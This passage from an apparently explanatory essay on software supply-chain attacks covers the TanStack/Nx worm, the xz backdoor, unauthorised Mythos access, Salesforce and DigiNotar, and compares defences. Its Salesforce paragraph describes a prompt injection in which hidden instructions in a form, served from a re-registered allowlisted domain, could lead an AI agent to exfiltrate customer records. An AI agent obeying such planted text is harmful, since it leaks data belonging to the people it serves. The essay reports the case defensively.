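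The other big breach took two more steps. At 20:43 on 11 May, a contributor to the build tool Nx installed a TanStack package that was 77 minutes old. Within about a minute, the attacker was using the contributor's GitHub token. Hsu explains in *Postmortem* that nobody noticed for a week. On 18 May, the attacker used the contributor's identity to release a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor VS Code. The release passed Microsoft's automatic checks. A maintainer happened to read a routine email about it, knew that nobody had planned a release, and removed it 17 minutes after the upload. The malicious version stayed up for 36 minutes on a second marketplace, which sends no such emails.

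One of the people who got the add-on worked at GitHub. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says that the attacker's claim to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories fits what the company has found. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* describes the full chain of compromises, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) also names Nx Console as how the attacker got in.

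The reach of the Nx release is hard to determine even after the fact. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. Hsu notes that one installation can be activated many times and that Microsoft's count may leave out automatic updates.

With a worm, the damage from each exposure depends on who the victim is, because a victim who publishes software can spread the worm to their own users. If each compromised publisher leads to 1.5 more on average, ten of them cause about 76 new compromises in the fifth round. If the average is 0.5, the outbreak dies out. Anything that makes stolen credentials harder to use, such as requiring a second person to approve a release, lowers this average for everyone.

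### Revocation and recovery

Grafana's mistake is easy to make. Suppose a company has to replace 500 credentials and has a 99.8 per cent chance of handling each one correctly. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so it will probably miss at least one, and the attacker needs only one.

Finding out what else the attacker had touched took much more work. Grafana froze all non-critical changes to its code on 18 May and began lifting the freeze eight days later. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 connected applications and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes in one critical repository. Grafana now requires short-lived credentials with narrow permissions in each repository before work on it resumes.

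Revoking a stolen credential can do damage. Tenable warns that the worm leaves behind a program that checks every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still works, and starts deleting files if it doesn't. Victims therefore have to remove the program before revoking the token, which gives the thief a little more time to use it.

OpenAI faced a slower version of the same problem. The worm reached two employees' devices and stole credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. If OpenAI had revoked its Mac certificate immediately, Apple's security checks could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced on 13 May that the company would wait until 12 June to revoke it, so that users had time to update. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked to stop Apple's systems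 from approving any new app signed with the old certificate, and promised to revoke it sooner if it saw signs of misuse. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a fake app without Apple's approval would be blocked by default. Without a second check like Apple's, a publisher would have to choose between breaking its own apps and leaving the thief with a working certificate.

GitHub replaced the key it uses to sign updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its service that companies run on their own machines. GitHub couldn't install the new public key on those machines, so each customer had to run a script to do it. Until they did, their server would reject genuine updates. An issuer can announce a revocation quickly, but it takes effect only when those who rely on the key act on it.

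### Four other ways in

The TanStack attacker took over a trusted pipeline for a few minutes. An attacker can also become a trusted person, use a trusted person's access, take over a name its owner has abandoned, or break into an issuer.

Xz is a compression tool that most Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its maintainer useful patches. Other accounts, which were probably part of the same scheme, complained that the project was moving too slowly, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first release, while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Jia Tan had spent more than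 two years on this one attempt, doing the work expected of a newcomer.

Unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview much faster. In April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them reportedly had access to some of Anthropic's systems through work for a contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model. The members reportedly didn't use it for hacking. Anthropic's vetting of its Glasswing partners didn't stop the group, because they never applied. Authentication succeeded because the contractor's worker was a genuine user, but the worker's account could reach a model the worker didn't need.

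Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, let its AI agents load content only from an allowlist of approved web domains. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found that one of those domains had expired, and registered it for about five dollars. They then put hidden instructions in a public enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it could follow those instructions and send customer records to the researchers' domain, which the allowlist still permitted. Salesforce took back the domain and tightened its controls that September. The allowlist entry had been correct when Salesforce added it, but became dangerous once the registration lapsed and anyone could register the domain.

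Of the four, the 2011 break-in at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar had the widest potential reach, because DigiNotar's certificates worked for any website. The attackers issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them, for Google's sites, exposed users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, to eavesdropping. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. In late August, about seven weeks after the attackers began issuing certificates, an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had rejected the false certificate because it checked Google's sites against a built-in list of acceptable keys instead of relying on DigiNotar alone.

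DigiNotar couldn't produce a complete list of the false certificates, so browser makers had to stop trusting all of its certificates, including those of many Dutch government websites. Microsoft delayed the change in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

### What would have stopped each attack

| Remedy | TanStack | xz | Mythos | Expired domain | DigiNotar |
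|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Too late for early victims | Limited the damage | Ends access once noticed | Would have stopped it | Slow and disruptive |
| Short-lived credentials | No, but would have helped some victims | No | Little help | Would have stopped it, if entries expired | Little help |
| Public logs | Could have raised the alarm sooner | No | No | No | Would have raised the alarm much sooner |
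| Isolated builders | Would have stopped it | Would have made it harder to hide | No | No | No |
| Independent rebuilding | Would have exposed it | Could have exposed it | No | No | No |
| Delayed adoption | Protected those who waited | Protected most users | No | No | No |
| Continued inspection | Exposed it in minutes | Exposed it in weeks | Could have exposed it | Exposed it | Exposed it in weeks |

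Revocation works best when one party controls all access. Anthropic can cut off an account on its own servers, leaving the user with only past answers. But stolen credentials and installed malware can keep causing harm long after npm removes a package. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the problem, unless a routine check can detect it. Salesforce, for example, could have removed the domain automatically on the day its registration lapsed.

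Short-lived credentials did not stop the TanStack attacker, whose code copied a token on the build machine and used it straight away. They would have helped later victims more. The Nx contributor's stolen token still worked more than four days after the theft, and the credential Grafana missed worked for at least two and a half days. A token that lasted an hour would have been useless by then, unless the thief still had a way to get new ones. Expiry does little against Jia Tan or the Mythos users, because a trusted person can log in again.

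Public logs help owners who watch them. The main browsers now generally accept only certificates that appear in public logs, a rule that grew out of the DigiNotar case. Under that rule, Google could have taken a day or so, instead of seven weeks, to spot a certificate it had never requested. The provenance for TanStack's malicious packages also relied on a public log, but the entries listed the right project and workflow, so only someone who knew that both release runs had failed would have found them odd.

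Isolated builders would have kept the altered files out of TanStack's release, but they would have helped less with xz. Jia Tan left the code that activated the backdoor out of the public repository and hid it in the release archives. If the project had required an isolated builder to make the archives from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put that code in the repository, where others might have seen it, although Jia Tan was the person best placed to review it.

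For the same reason, building xz from its repository would have produced a different library than building it from the official archive, which would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. SLSA points out that an independent rebuilder wouldn't share the TanStack project's cache, so its packages would have been clean. But a rebuild takes time, and Grafana's machines installed the malicious code after a minute, so comparing packages protects only users who wait for the result before installing.

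Waiting was the easiest protection against the TanStack attack. A package manager can be set to reject any version less than, say, seven days old. OpenAI was introducing such a rule when the attack happened, and says the two affected devices didn't have it yet. The project the Nx contributor was working on had set a seven-day delay, but its package manager was too old to support the setting and ignored it without a warning. Any delay longer than 77 minutes would have been enough. A week wouldn't have been enough for the xz backdoor, which took five weeks to expose. Most Linux users escaped it because stable versions of Linux take much longer than that to adopt new releases.

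However, delaying updates also holds back security fixes. Suppose a company installs 500 updates a year, and one update in 10,000 is malicious. If people discover 90 per cent of malicious updates within a week, a seven-day delay prevents 0.045 infections a year. Suppose also that ten of the updates fix serious holes, and that each open hole carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a break-in per day. Waiting a week to install those ten adds 0.07 break-ins a year, more than the delay prevents. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why urgent fixes need an exemption. It would be safer to base the exemption on an advisory from someone outside the project than on the publisher's word, because an attacker can call any release a security fix.

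Restricting who can contribute would also have made the TanStack attack harder. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack considered limiting pull requests afterwards. GitHub's setting that lets only collaborators open pull requests would have blocked the attacker's. A script like Vouch's, which closes a stranger's request after it has opened, might have been too late, because the dangerous workflow started automatically. But TanStack was able to fix the fault without turning away honest newcomers, by removing that workflow's trigger.

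Inspection has to continue after a source becomes trusted, but each user can do little of it if users share what they find. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies that use the same library inspects a random 1 per cent of its updates and catches half of the malicious ones it inspects. The chance that all 1,000 miss a given malicious update is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, provided that their inspectors don't all miss the same kinds of attack. But a warning helps only the companies that haven't installed the update yet, so most of them would have to wait a few days before installing anything new.
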